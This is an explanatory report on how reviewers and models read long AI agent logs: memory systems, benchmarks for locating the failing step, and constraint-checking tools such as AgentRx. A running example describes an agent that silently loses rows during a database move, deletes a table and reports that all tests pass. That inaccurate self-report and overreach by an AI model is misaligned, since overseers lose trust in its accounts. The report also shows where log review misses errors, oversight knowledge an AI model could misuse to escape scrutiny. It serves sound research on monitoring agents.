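In a sample of 720 questions, 72 percent required evidence from more than one step, and that evidence spanned about 16 steps on average. Answering these questions is harder than looking up a single line, but most cross-chunk errors in a very long run would span more steps.

Another model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers right or wrong, and agreed with human judges on 93 percent of 300 answers. The same model answered the questions in the main comparison, so the scores below, in percent correct, differ only because of the information the model had.

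| Source of the answer | Recall | Causal | State updating | State abstraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log itself, cut in the middle if too long | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 | 51.8 |
| AMA-Agent (extracted states, with tools to search the log) | 62.4 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 57.2 |
| MemoRAG (original passages, found with help from a compressed copy) | 47.1 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 36.6 | 46.1 |
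| Similarity search over original passages | 48.4 | 49.7 | 35.2 | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| MemoryBank (chunk summaries and an overall summary) | 32.3 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 34.0 |
| MemAgent (running summary) | 25.5 | 33.8 | 28.5 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 20.1 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.0 |
| SimpleMem (fixed fields) | 20.1 | 18.8 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 18.1 |
| Mem1 (running summary) | 11.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

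The benchmark's creators also built AMA-Agent. None of the 15 existing memory systems they tested, seven of which are in the table, did as well as giving the model the log itself, even though the log was sometimes incomplete. Qwen3-32B has a context window of 32,768 tokens, so for longer runs the experimenters kept the beginning and end of the log and removed the middle. The model received about a tenth of the text of a typical research run.

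The two running-summary systems did especially badly, but they read only 5,000 tokens at a time and could write only about 1,000 tokens at each update, however long the trajectory became. Higher limits might have raised their scores considerably. Most of the other systems also ran with default settings that their developers had chosen for other kinds of text, mainly conversations.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model with access to the log and a 400,000-token window, answered 72.3 percent of the questions correctly, more than any of these systems. AMA-Agent was not tested with GPT-5.2, so we don't know which approach would do better with the same model. Still, when the log fits in the window, a team with a good model has reason to compare any extracted record with having the model read the log directly.

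### What happens to order, cause and change

On average, the 15 existing memory systems in *AMA-Bench* score 29 points below the log on recall, 18 on state updating, 13 on causal inference and 11 on state abstraction. One of them, MemoRAG, scores three points above the log on causal questions. *AMA-Bench* says existing systems fail because they don't capture causal and objective information, but these scores suggest that recall is a bigger problem than causal inference.

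Recall in this benchmark mostly means knowing when and in what order things happened, so the largest loss is in the order of events. The smaller loss on causal questions may partly reflect guessing. A model that knows an agent can't drop an object it isn't carrying needs only one fact from the log to explain why an action failed, but it can't work out from general knowledge whether the failure happened at step 14 or step 16.

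Questions about changed states are harder because the log often doesn't state the answer. In one example, the agent sees a yellow box, a purple box and a green ball, takes a step forward, and then sees only the yellow box and the green ball. To answer which object disappeared, a model reading the log has to compare the two observations. A good record would already state that the purple box is out of sight, so recording changes as they happen can make a record easier to use than the log.

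In practice, the records usually made answers less accurate. In a test on a simulated world of rooms and objects, the model answered 46 percent of questions correctly when given exactly the original steps it needed for each one. Accuracy fell to 27 percent when MemoryBank's summaries replaced those steps, and to 26 percent when the system also had to find the right summaries itself, so almost all of MemoryBank's loss came from writing the record. HippoRAG2, which builds a graph of extracted facts but retrieves passages, fell from 46 to 37 percent with its own record of the right steps, then to 21 percent when it had to find them. Search was the bigger problem for that system. Even with the original steps, the model got more than half of the questions wrong, so better records could not have fixed everything.

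The best form of record seems to depend on the question. Similarity search scores 16 points higher than MemoryBank on recall, but MemoryBank scores three points higher on state abstraction, where its overall summary probably helps. For questions about how often something happened, AMA-Agent's instructions require the model to write a short program that goes through the whole trajectory, because a search returns only a few steps and any count based on them will be too low.

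### Copying word for word

AMA-Agent's extraction prompt requires the model to copy commands, numbers, errors, table and column names, web addresses, dates, response codes and computed results verbatim. The model applies this rule only to "key" steps, where the state changed, the agent ran a command, an important result appeared, or the agent turned to a new sub-goal.

Copying keeps exact values and gives a reviewer a string to search for in the original log. The drop from 46 to 27 percent with MemoryBank's summaries suggests that rewording and shortening do significant harm. It doesn't show how much of that harm exact copying would prevent, because the summaries also left things out. *AMA-Bench* doesn't report a comparison of AMA-Agent with and without the copying rule.

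The rule can also conflict with the aim of keeping the record short. In a coding agent's log, nearly every step runs a command, so nearly every step could qualify as key, and some commands contain whole files. The paper describes the extraction as deliberately discarding layout code and routine error traces, but its prompt requires exact error messages, so a model has to pick out which lines of a long trace are routine.

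### What a fixed set of fields rules out

A better model can't remove the limits of a fixed set of fields. Suppose two runs differ only in the number of rows imported, and no field records that number. Their extracted tables are identical, so anyone working only from the table must give the same answer for both runs. If the question is how many rows were imported, that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

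SimpleMem shows how poorly records can work when their fields were designed for another setting. It divides each memory into a restatement, keywords, locations, persons, entities and topics. These fields suit conversations, but a software log contains few persons, and none of the fields corresponds to an exit code or a changed value. SimpleMem answered 18 percent of the questions correctly, though its search and other settings may also have contributed to that score.

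Mem0 failed in a similar way. It extracted four facts from a short text in which a man gives his name, job, dog's name and favourite food, but none from 15 steps of an agent moving around a bathroom. Its extraction prompt targets stable facts about people and things, while a log consists mostly of actions and their results.

The simplest remedy is to add a free-text field. DENSE has a free-form summary beside its more specific fields, and AMA-Agent goes further by letting the model invent fields for each step. Both give the model a place to record unforeseen details, but it must still notice them and judge them worth recording. Free text alone is not enough, since the running summaries consisted entirely of it and scored between 12 and 28 percent. AMA-Agent scored much higher, which is consistent with flexible fields helping but doesn't prove it, because the system differs from the others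 in many ways.

Flexible fields also make steps harder to compare. If the model records one row count under "result" and another under "finding", a script that compares row counts will miss one of them. A catch-all field can also fill up with clutter, which may be why AMA-Agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep unrelated context out of the "change" field. A team could avoid some of these problems by keeping a few fixed fields, such as the command and its exit code, and adding one free field for anything unusual.

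The evidence is stronger for keeping the raw steps accessible. AMA-Agent first searches its record for the five most relevant entries and judges whether they are enough to answer the question. If not, it can fetch neighbouring steps or run a program over the original trajectory. In a sample of 200 questions, it fetched other steps for 10 percent and ran a program for 23.5 percent. Without these tools, its average score fell from 57 to 44 percent. If the entire loss came from the roughly one-third of questions that needed the tools, accuracy on those questions fell by nearly 40 points.

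The extracted record mattered about as much. Replacing it with a similarity search over the original text lowered the score to 43 percent. State updating had the largest proportional drop, from 53 to 36. Access to the log therefore works best with a record that shows where to look.

Fan and colleagues' summarizer decides which raw observations to restore while it is writing the summary, so an observation that becomes important later may already be missing. AMA-Agent can go back to the log after it receives the question, but its search can still fail if the model wrongly judges the first five entries sufficient and never opens the log.

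A second extraction can record details that the original fields left out, using new fields chosen after a first look. A reviewer who becomes suspicious about row counts could have a model reread every step and record any count it finds. This would often be affordable. Liu and colleagues list Gemini 3 Flash Preview at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At those prices, rereading the 1.2-million-token log of the database move and writing 50 tokens per step would cost about 65 cents, before any reasoning tokens. Repeating this for thousands of runs would cost more, but a reviewer could limit it to the suspicious ones.

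None of these papers tests a full second extraction by a model. The closest evidence comes from AMA-Agent, which uses programs to extract new information from the log once the question is known. Programs take little compute and cover every step, but they find only what someone can specify in code. For example, a search for the word "rows" would miss a row count printed without a label.

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows what to ask. The annotators of *AMA-Bench* wrote their questions with the trajectory in front of them and made sure that each had a clear answer in the log. A reviewer who has seen only the extracted table has to work out from that table what else to extract.

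## Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a run fails, a reviewer can ask specifically which step caused the failure. Answering requires knowing both the order of events and the links between them, so the question tests whether a way of reading a log preserves them. A model that reads a log in pieces may notice every visible error and still blame the step where the problem appeared instead of the one where it began.

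### Three ways to read a failed log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs. In most of these runs, several agents took turns working on one question. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the logs, each of which has at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose agents specialize in tasks such as browsing the web.

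Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, which took 84 hours in total. If correcting any one of several steps would have made the run succeed, the earliest counts as decisive. The experts judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents.

GPT-4o then tried to find the same agent and step in three ways:

- Whole log: one call receives the question and the entire log, and names an agent and a step.
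- Growing prefixes: the first call receives step 1, the next receives steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each call judges whether the newest step contains an error that could hinder the task. The procedure stops at the first "yes" and reports that step.
- Repeated halving: a call receives the log and picks the half that contains the most critical mistake. The next call receives only that half, and the process repeats until one step remains.

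For a log of 128 equally long steps, reading the whole log takes one call, reading successive prefixes takes up to 128, and repeated halving takes seven. Halving reads about twice as many tokens as the single call, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on approaches 2. Reading every prefix would take about 64 times as many as the single call. On the Magentic-One logs, the averages were 17,106 tokens for the whole log, 34,659 for halving and 87,720 for prefixes. Prefix reading used only about five times as many tokens as the single call, so it must often have stopped early.

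The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the question the agents had worked on. "Short" means logs of at most 10 steps, and "long" means the Magentic-One logs.

| Way of reading | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Growing prefixes | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
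| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent at fault, probably because that requires comparing what all the agents did. For finding the step where the run went wrong, random guessing beat all three methods on short logs. The percentages for long logs correspond to only two, five and four correct answers, too few to rank the methods. Providing the right answer to the original question raised step accuracy on short logs to about 25 percent for the prefix and halving methods, but hardly helped on long logs. On logs of more than 90 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

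On the long logs, however, reading the whole log came within five steps of the labelled step 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for reading prefixes and 36 percent for halving. A reviewer who will open the log anyway may find this more useful than a few extra exact hits. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined two methods, reading the whole log to choose which agent to blame and then reading prefixes to judge only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on long logs from 7.9 to 12.3 percent and used 149,177 tokens per log.

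### Why prefixes stop early and halving loses the evidence

A prefix reader has to judge each step without knowing what comes next. If the agent in the database move mistypes a command at step 20 and corrects it at step 21, the reader may answer "yes" at step 20 and never reach the import. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless steps, it has an 83 percent chance of reaching step 10 but only an 11 percent chance of reaching step 112. The prompt includes an instruction not to be overly critical, which should reduce false alarms but also makes it easier to pass over an import that ends with exit code 0. If the reader reaches step 112, it is well placed to find the error, because the prefix still contains the row count from step 38.

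Halving can separate two steps that reveal an error only together. The paper gives two versions of the procedure. Its prompts show the model the current range and ask which half to keep, while its pseudocode shows the model only the first half and asks whether there is an error in it. On the 300 steps of the database move, the pseudocode could run like this:

1. The model reads steps 1 to 150. Both row counts are there, so it can notice that 14 rows are missing, and the search keeps this half.
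2. It reads steps 1 to 75. The count of 12,480 is correct and nothing else is wrong, so the search moves to steps 76 to 150.
3. It reads steps 76 to 113, which include "12466 rows imported" but not the earlier count. Nothing looks wrong here either, so the search moves on to steps 114 to 150 and ends at a step that has nothing to do with the loss.

The version in the prompts has the same problem. The model can correctly choose steps 76 to 150 when its input includes both counts, but every later call has to narrow that range without the count from step 38. Each choice is also final. A log of 300 steps takes nine choices, and if each is right 90 percent of the time, the search ends at the right step 39 percent of the time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues attribute halving's middling results to the amount of text the model is given at once, but they did not test that explanation.

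### LongRCA Bench: 1,140 longer runs

Most of the Who&When logs are far shorter than the runs that need condensing. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, with a maximum of 728. Travel planning accounts for 60 percent of them. The others involve repairing software, working in a terminal, browsing websites and handling service requests. The decisive step in each run is the earliest one to introduce an error that is relevant to the failure and never repaired. Steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error don't count.

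In one of these runs, a user asks for a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. A search at step 72 returns accommodation prices with no indication of whether they are per night. From step 73, the accommodation agent records them as totals for two nights, including $317 for the place eventually chosen. The planner uses that figure, a verifier approves the budget, and a manager corrects a separate $100 arithmetic mistake but not this one. Prices in this dataset are per night, so flights and lodging alone come to $1,230. As in the database move, an accurate chunk summary could still hide the mistake.

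Twenty-two graduate students in computer science labelled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. They had the task, the full history and the result of the official check, and recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and their reasons. They also had summaries by DeepSeek V4 Flash to help them navigate the history. They had to base their labels on the original record, but an omission in a summary could still have influenced where they looked. Two experts settled disagreements, and a final check of 1,200 runs removed 60.

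The benchmark compares the three ways of reading with three newer methods. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) introduced ECHO, which shortens steps more the further they are from the one being examined. FALAT traces dependencies among decisions, messages and tool outputs. RCTA is Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method. All six used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found the exact step, grouped by run length.

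| Method | All runs | 10–63 steps | 64–129 | 130–172 | 173–220 | 221–728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCTA | 24.1 | 34.8 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 27.9 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Whole log | 7.6 | 21.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Growing prefixes | 5.3 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Repeated halving | 3.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

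The accuracy of whole-log reading fell from 21 percent on the shortest runs to about 1 or 2 percent on runs of more than 172 steps. RCTA also lost accuracy beyond 63 steps but then stayed at around 20 percent. Length may not be the only cause, because the mix of tasks also differs between the length groups. Always choosing the agent most often at fault in each kind of task would correctly name the responsible agent 40.3 percent of the time. Only RCTA did better, at 51.1 percent.

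The benchmark measures the distance from the decisive step to the end of the run, which has a median of 48 steps and exceeds 100 in 28 percent of runs. It doesn't record when the first symptom appeared, so it can't show how accuracy depends on the distance between cause and symptom. Distance to the end is a poor substitute because an error can show up at once and go unrepaired for hundreds of steps. Accuracy did not consistently fall as the distance to the end grew. On web browsing, the accuracy of whole-log reading dropped from 28.6 percent when the error came within about the last nine steps to 4.5 percent when more than 33 steps followed it. On travel planning, RCTA's accuracy rose slightly with distance, from 16.3 to 21.4 percent.

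### Summaries that nominate steps

RCTA is a chunked pipeline, but it uses its summaries only to decide where to look:

1. A program cuts the log into chunks of at most 80 steps and about 32,000 characters, and repeats up to five steps from the previous chunk at the start of each.
2. A model summarizes each chunk and nominates steps that may have contributed to the failure.
3. Another call arranges the summaries into an outline of the run.
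4. A program fetches the original text of up to 80 nominated steps. For each, it adds the nearest earlier instruction from one agent to another, if the log has one.
5. A final call compares the steps with those instructions and decides whether the error was already in an instruction or arose when an agent carried it out.

The instructions preserve the causal link between an instruction and its execution, which chunk summaries tend to drop because the two can be far apart. In 41 test runs, the decisive step was such an instruction. RCTA found it in 51 percent of these runs, but in only 24 percent when the researchers withheld the added instructions. In 39 other runs that had instructions but went wrong elsewhere, withholding them made no difference. All 80 runs were software or terminal tasks with the same team structure, so the benefit may not carry over to other teams.

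The nominations are a serious weak point. In a test on 200 runs, the nominated steps included the decisive step only 51 percent of the time, or 63 percent after the program had added the instructions. The final answer was right in 28 percent of runs. The final call therefore never received the text of the decisive step in more than a third of the runs, and it received that text but chose a different step in over half of the rest. The three-part loss decomposition from the experiments on splitting would assign the first loss to the workers and the second to the manager.

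Better nominations may not help as much as these figures suggest. When the researchers replaced the nominated steps with evenly spaced ones and removed the cues about their location, accuracy fell by only six points, to 22 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Results also varied between repetitions, with three attempts on the same 30 runs scoring 27, 30 and 43 percent. The comparison did not give every method the same token budget, so part of RCTA's lead may come from reading more.

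### Nearby steps in full, distant steps as milestones

Splitting a run into plain chunks cuts off adjacent steps at a boundary as completely as distant ones. ECHO avoids this by building a separate view of the run around every step. The view keeps the step and its immediate neighbours in full, key decisions from steps two or three away, and short summaries of steps four to six away. From steps further away, it keeps only milestones, such as a change of plan or a recurring error. The causes of a step are often close by, so this preserves most local links, and the milestones give some idea of what happened elsewhere.

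Finding a distant cause depends on what the program keeps as a milestone. ECHO selects text with fixed patterns, such as a sentence that begins with "Therefore" or contains "I conclude", "failed" or "unable". Its published extraction code returns only the first match, cut to 50 or 20 words, and uses the opening sentence if nothing matches. If the agent in the database move had written, "Based on the schema, I will load the orders now," the program could keep that sentence and drop the row count printed below it. Step 112 is 127 steps from the failed test, so the view around the test would include at most a milestone from that step. Banerjee and colleagues suggest designing agents to use words that match the patterns, but this wouldn't help flag an error the agent hasn't noticed.

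After building these views, ECHO has three models assess the run in different roles, such as a skeptic or a detail analyst. They vote on which agent was at fault and then on which step, with votes weighted by confidence. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the complete method found the exact step in about 27 percent of both short and long Who&When logs.

Much of this improvement came from the panel rather than the layered views. Using the four layers instead of a view of only the neighbouring steps raised step accuracy by 2 to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The layers helped more with naming the agent, with a gain of up to 16 points on a sample of the hand-built team's shorter logs. Another test, also limited to shorter logs, used a language model instead of the fixed patterns to select the text. Step accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 28 percent for the standard version on all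 the long logs, but token use tripled. Because the two samples differ, the gap can't be credited entirely to better selection, but it is large enough to suggest that the patterns miss a lot.

### Links between steps in Adaptive Influence Graphs

Distance matters less if the record shows which steps depended on which earlier ones. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) use one model to turn the log of a failed run into a graph and another to search the graph for the cause.

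The first model reads parts of the log with tools and groups steps into nodes. A typical node records what an agent did, what it received, what it produced and which steps the node covers. When a later node reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure, the model links the two and notes what was passed on and what harm it did. A critic then checks the graph against the log for up to three rounds. The searching model starts at a suspicious node and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the raw log confirms that the error came from there.

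In the database move, a link could connect the import at step 112 to the failed test at step 239, with a note that the new table lacked 14 rows. Merging chunk summaries can easily remove that link.

The model that builds the graph needs some indication of what went wrong before it can draw such a link. In Who&When the run is known to have failed, whereas the database move ends with a report that all tests pass. The links also trace errors, so the correct count at step 38 might not get one, even though it proves that the later count is wrong. The searching model could still find the correct count with a text search of the whole log, but only if it searched for it. It answered from the graph alone in only 1.6 percent of runs, but in 61 percent the first log entry it opened was also its final answer. The graph may have led it to the right entry, or the model may seldom revise its first choice.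 Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that they could not score the graphs directly, because no reference graphs exist.

The table shows step accuracy, in percent, on the short Who&When logs.

| What the model read | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 20.6 | 19.8 | 46.4 |
| Log grouped into agents' turns | 48.4 | 45.2 | 48.8 |
| Simple graph, in one call | 49.6 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
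| Adaptive graph, searched with tools | 54.0 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

For Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek, most of the gain came from grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which a program does without adding any information or dependence links. One possible reason is that models miscount steps in the raw log. The original Who&When prompt includes instructions for counting steps, and a model that finds the right message but miscounts gets no credit. Consistent with this, 76 percent of Sonnet 4's wrong answers from the raw log still named the right agent.

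On failures at step 5 or later, the full method raised Sonnet 4's accuracy from 10.8 to 40.5 percent. Bakish and colleagues conclude that the gains are concentrated on these later failures, where consequences can hide the origin. In relative terms, later failures did improve more, with accuracy rising almost fourfold. But accuracy across all these logs rose by 33 percentage points, so if both figures come from the same runs, earlier failures must have gained slightly more than the 30 points of the later ones. None of the logs has more than 10 steps, so even the later failures are not very late, and the paper doesn't say how many of them there were.

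Opus 5 gained less, rising from 46.4 to 55.2 percent, or 11 more correct answers on 125 logs. On the 58 long logs, it found the step in 13 with a single reading, 15 with growing prefixes and 17 with the graph. The two-log difference between prefixes and the graph is too small to show an advantage, even though dependence links should matter most on long logs. FALAT, which also follows dependencies, did worst of the six methods on *LongRCA Bench* with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but came close to ECHO with Kimi K3. Adaptive Influence Graphs have not yet been tested on runs as long as those in *LongRCA Bench*.

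### Sending the judge back to the log

A different approach leaves the log as it is and has the model search it repeatedly. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that models settle on a plausible cause too early and leave much of a long log unread. In their method, Continual Search, a model with file-reading tools gives an initial diagnosis. Over three more turns, prompts tell it to challenge that diagnosis and look for evidence it hasn't examined. In a control condition, the extra prompts only tell it to reconsider and verify its answer.

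The largest test covers 50 failed runs with a median of 286,000 tokens of logs and other files. Scores reflect whether the model names the right category of cause, not the exact step. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.61 with Continual Search but only to 0.48 in the control, where the model was simply asked to think again. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.36 to 0.57 in both conditions.

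On TELBench, where the task is to find the earliest harmful passage in a research agent's log, Continual Search raised accuracy from 18 to 24 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 9 to 15 percent with Opus 4.8. TELBench has 33 logs, so each improvement amounts to two more logs answered correctly. The improvement was smaller on TRAIL, a set of 148 logs with a median length of 100,000 tokens. The share of errors that Opus 4.8 both located and classified correctly rose from 13.3 to 15.2 percent, while its F1 score for naming the types of error rose more, from 0.48 to 0.54.

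The model read more when told to search. On TRAIL, the distinct text it had seen grew from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens over the four turns, compared with 21,000 in the control. That is still only about a quarter of a median log, so an inconspicuous line like "12466 rows imported" could easily go unread. On short logs, including those of Who&When and AgentRx, the first diagnosis had already covered most of the evidence, and further turns often led the model to abandon a correct answer.

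Raj and colleagues' method has no condensing stage that could permanently remove the decisive step. The model can still miss steps, depending on which parts of the log it reads, but another turn can correct the omission. A reviewer could also combine the approaches by using chunk summaries to decide where in the log the model should look first.

### Do stronger models still need the structure?

On short logs, using a stronger model gives most of the benefit of grouping. Opus 5 scored 46 percent when reading raw Who&When logs, almost as much as Sonnet 4 with the grouped version. On the long logs, Opus 5 found 13 of 58 decisive steps in a single reading, while GPT-4o had found two.

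Structure still helps considerably on runs of 150 steps. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared models on 200 of their runs, 40 from each kind of task:

| Model | Whole log | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.5 | 13.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 18.5 | 30.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash with RCTA scored ten points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole log. Compared with using the whole log, RCTA raised DeepSeek's score by 19.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 13, which suggests that the gain will shrink as models improve, though 13 points is still large. The smallest model gained least from RCTA, perhaps because it also has to write the summaries and nominate the steps.

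RCTA's accuracy varied little among the three best models. It was between 30 and 31.5 percent for two of them and 28 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the table leaves out. Its errors also differ from those of the simpler methods. With each of the four stronger models, at least one of the five other methods found the right step in 27 to 40 runs where RCTA did not. These runs show that the models could find some of the steps RCTA missed, but they don't show how well a combination of methods would do, because nobody can tell in advance which method to believe. In only 56 of the 200 runs did every method fail with all four models.

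### When annotators choose different steps

A low score means less if people can't agree on the answer either. In *LongRCA Bench*, 294 runs had labels from more than one student. Pairs of students named the same agent 66 percent of the time but the same step only 40 percent of the time, and 38 percent of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. In Who&When, the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them.

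This much disagreement limits how high a model could reasonably score, but the models are probably still well below that limit. If two students agree 40 percent of the time, each finds the final label about 63 percent of the time, assuming they work independently, are equally accurate, and never choose the same wrong step. That is roughly twice the best model's score. The estimate is rough, because students can misread a run in the same way, and the runs with several labels may not be typical.

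The ranking of the methods is more reliable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues rescored the 294 runs 10,000 times, picking one student's label at random for each run, and RCTA came first every time. This accounts for differences between the students, but not for mistakes they all make, such as stopping at the same conspicuous error.

Some disagreement comes from how the faulty step is defined, not from careless reading. In the database move, the rows went missing at step 112, when the agent ran the import. But the agent had already written the script that skips unreadable dates, and *LongRCA Bench* doesn't count a step that merely carries out an earlier error. An annotator could therefore choose the step where the agent wrote the script. Other benchmarks use the point where failure becomes inevitable, which would be the deletion at step 171. Each answer is useful for a different purpose: fixing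 the script, checking the import or restricting the agent's right to delete tables.

The labels can also depend on facts outside the log. The price mistake in the travel run counts as an error because the dataset's rules define prices as per night, but the search result in the log gives no unit. The official check had failed that run for other reasons and never tested the budget. In Who&When, annotators had to name one agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

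Rerunning the agent from a corrected step would test a label directly and match the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues start from. Each step would need several reruns, since an agent can succeed or fail by chance. Some environments also can't be restored to an earlier state. For the database move, an engineer would need a copy of the old table from before step 171.

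## Rule checks before a model's verdict: AgentRx

A model that looks for the step where a run went wrong has to find the errors and then decide which one mattered. Fixed checks can find some of the errors first. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step of a failed run against a set of constraints, logs every violation, and gives the log to a model along with the run. A model also writes the constraints, many of them for a single run, whereas an engineer might write the two rules in the database example once and use them for years.

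### Where the constraints come from

A program first converts the agent's log into a common format with numbered steps. GPT-5, the model in the main experiments, then writes two sets of constraints. Global constraints come from the descriptions of the agent's tools and from any written policy it must follow. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, an article announcing the software, gives the example "Do not delete data without user confirmation". Dynamic constraints come from the task and the run, such as a requirement that a total the agent reports match the figures a tool returned.

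The model can write the dynamic constraints all at once after reading the whole run, or step by step from the record up to that point. Writing them step by step takes a lot of compute on long runs, because the model rereads the growing record at every step.

Each constraint has a guard and an assertion. The guard is the condition for applying the constraint to a step, for example that the step calls a certain tool. If the constraint applies, the assertion returns "satisfied" or "violated", with the evidence.

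Some assertions are short Python functions, which can test whether a call has all its arguments or whether two numbers are equal. Others need a language model because the evidence is in ordinary language. One published check of this type tests whether a shop's agent described a cancellation with the right order number, and whether the customer agreed before the agent went ahead. The checking model marks each criterion as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear, and reports a violation only if at least one criterion is a clear fail.

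### A miscounted list of T-shirts

One of the paper's examples comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated retail customer. The agent looks up a product with a tool called get_product_details, which returns a list of T-shirt variants and whether each is available. At step 7 it tells the customer that there are 11 available options. Suppose, with invented counts, that the list contains 12 variants, of which 10 are available. The check then runs like this:

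| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Guard | step 7 is a message from the agent that mentions T-shirts |
| Evidence | the latest get_product_details result before step 7, with 10 variants marked available |
| Assertion | the number in the message equals the number of available variants |
| Verdict | violated, because 11 is not 10 |
| Log entry | step 7, the constraint's name, the evidence, and "misinterpretation of tool output" as a possible type of failure |

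The log contains only violations, so a constraint that was satisfied or didn't apply leaves no entry.

Code checks can also be wrong. This one looks for a number directly before the word "available" and otherwise takes the first number in the message. If the agent had correctly written "We sell 2 styles of T-shirt, with 10 options available", the code would have compared 2 with 10 and recorded a violation.

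### From the log to a verdict

The judge is a model that receives the task, the entire run and the violation log. Its instructions state that some violations may be false alarms or irrelevant, and it can overrule them. It must go through the failures in order, checking later steps for evidence that the agent recovered from each one. The first failure without a recovery is the critical step.

The judge also assigns one of nine types of failure, such as a malformed tool call, invented information, or a website that blocks automated visitors. The documentation for the released software, *AgentRx*, lists ten, presumably because the judge can also answer "inconclusive". In some tests the judge had a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each type.

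### 115 failed runs

The benchmark in the paper's first edition contains 29 failed runs from τ-bench, 42 from Flash and 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, with median lengths of 36, 3 and 33 steps respectively. Flash is a team of agents that works through troubleshooting guides for incidents in production systems. Each Flash step is one step of the guide and contains about eight smaller actions. Even the Magentic-One runs average only 16,484 tokens, so a current model can easily read a typical run in one call.

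Annotators marked every failure in a run, then worked backwards from the end to find the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. This took 42.7 hours for the 115 runs. Their answer can differ from the Who&When label for the same run. In one case, the Who&When label is step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't open some documents. Because the team of agents recovered from that problem by switching agents, Barke and colleagues chose step 33, where another agent tried to open a file that didn't exist.

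### Accuracy with and without the log

The table compares the GPT-5 judge's results without and with the violation log. The judge had no checklist in either case. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three repetitions.

| Runs | Constraints written | Step, no log | Step, with log | Type, no log | Type, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | all at once | 32.2 | 47.1 | 25.3 | 37.9 |
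| τ-bench | step by step | 32.2 | 41.4 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Flash | all at once | 80.9 | 81.8 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Flash | step by step | 80.9 | 76.2 | 53.9 | 57.1 |
| Magentic-One, all 44 runs | all at once | 31.8 | 25.0 | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Magentic-One, 27 runs of at most 50 steps | step by step | 42.0 | 45.7 | 39.5 | 43.2 |

The log clearly helped on τ-bench, although the gain of 15 percentage points amounts to about four more runs out of 29. Elsewhere the effect was small or negative. On the full Magentic-One set, the judge found three fewer critical steps with the log than without it.

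One likely reason is the number of failures per run. Annotators marked 39 failures in the 29 τ-bench runs, or 1.3 per run, so a violation that points to a real failure usually points to the critical one. The Magentic-One runs average 6.7 failures. In one of them, annotators marked 22 failures and identified the first as critical, at step 5, where an agent failed to find arrival times for a given date. Even a log that listed exactly those 22 would leave the judge to choose among them. This matters for long runs because they give an agent more chances to fail and recover.

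The published headline gains are 23.6 points in locating the failure and 22.9 in identifying its cause, but the largest gains over the plain judge in the paper's main results are 21.8 and 14.9 points, both on τ-bench with the best of several variants. For Flash and the full Magentic-One set, the paper's reported step accuracy for AgentRx comes from variants that used the checklist without the violation log.

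Barke and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on τ-bench. Step accuracy was 41.4 percent with only global constraints, 43.7 with only dynamic ones and 48.3 with both. In another test, where the model wrote constraints step by step, code checks alone raised accuracy from 32.2 to 36.8 percent. Adding checks that rely on a model's judgment raised it to 41.4, so these accounted for half of the total gain.

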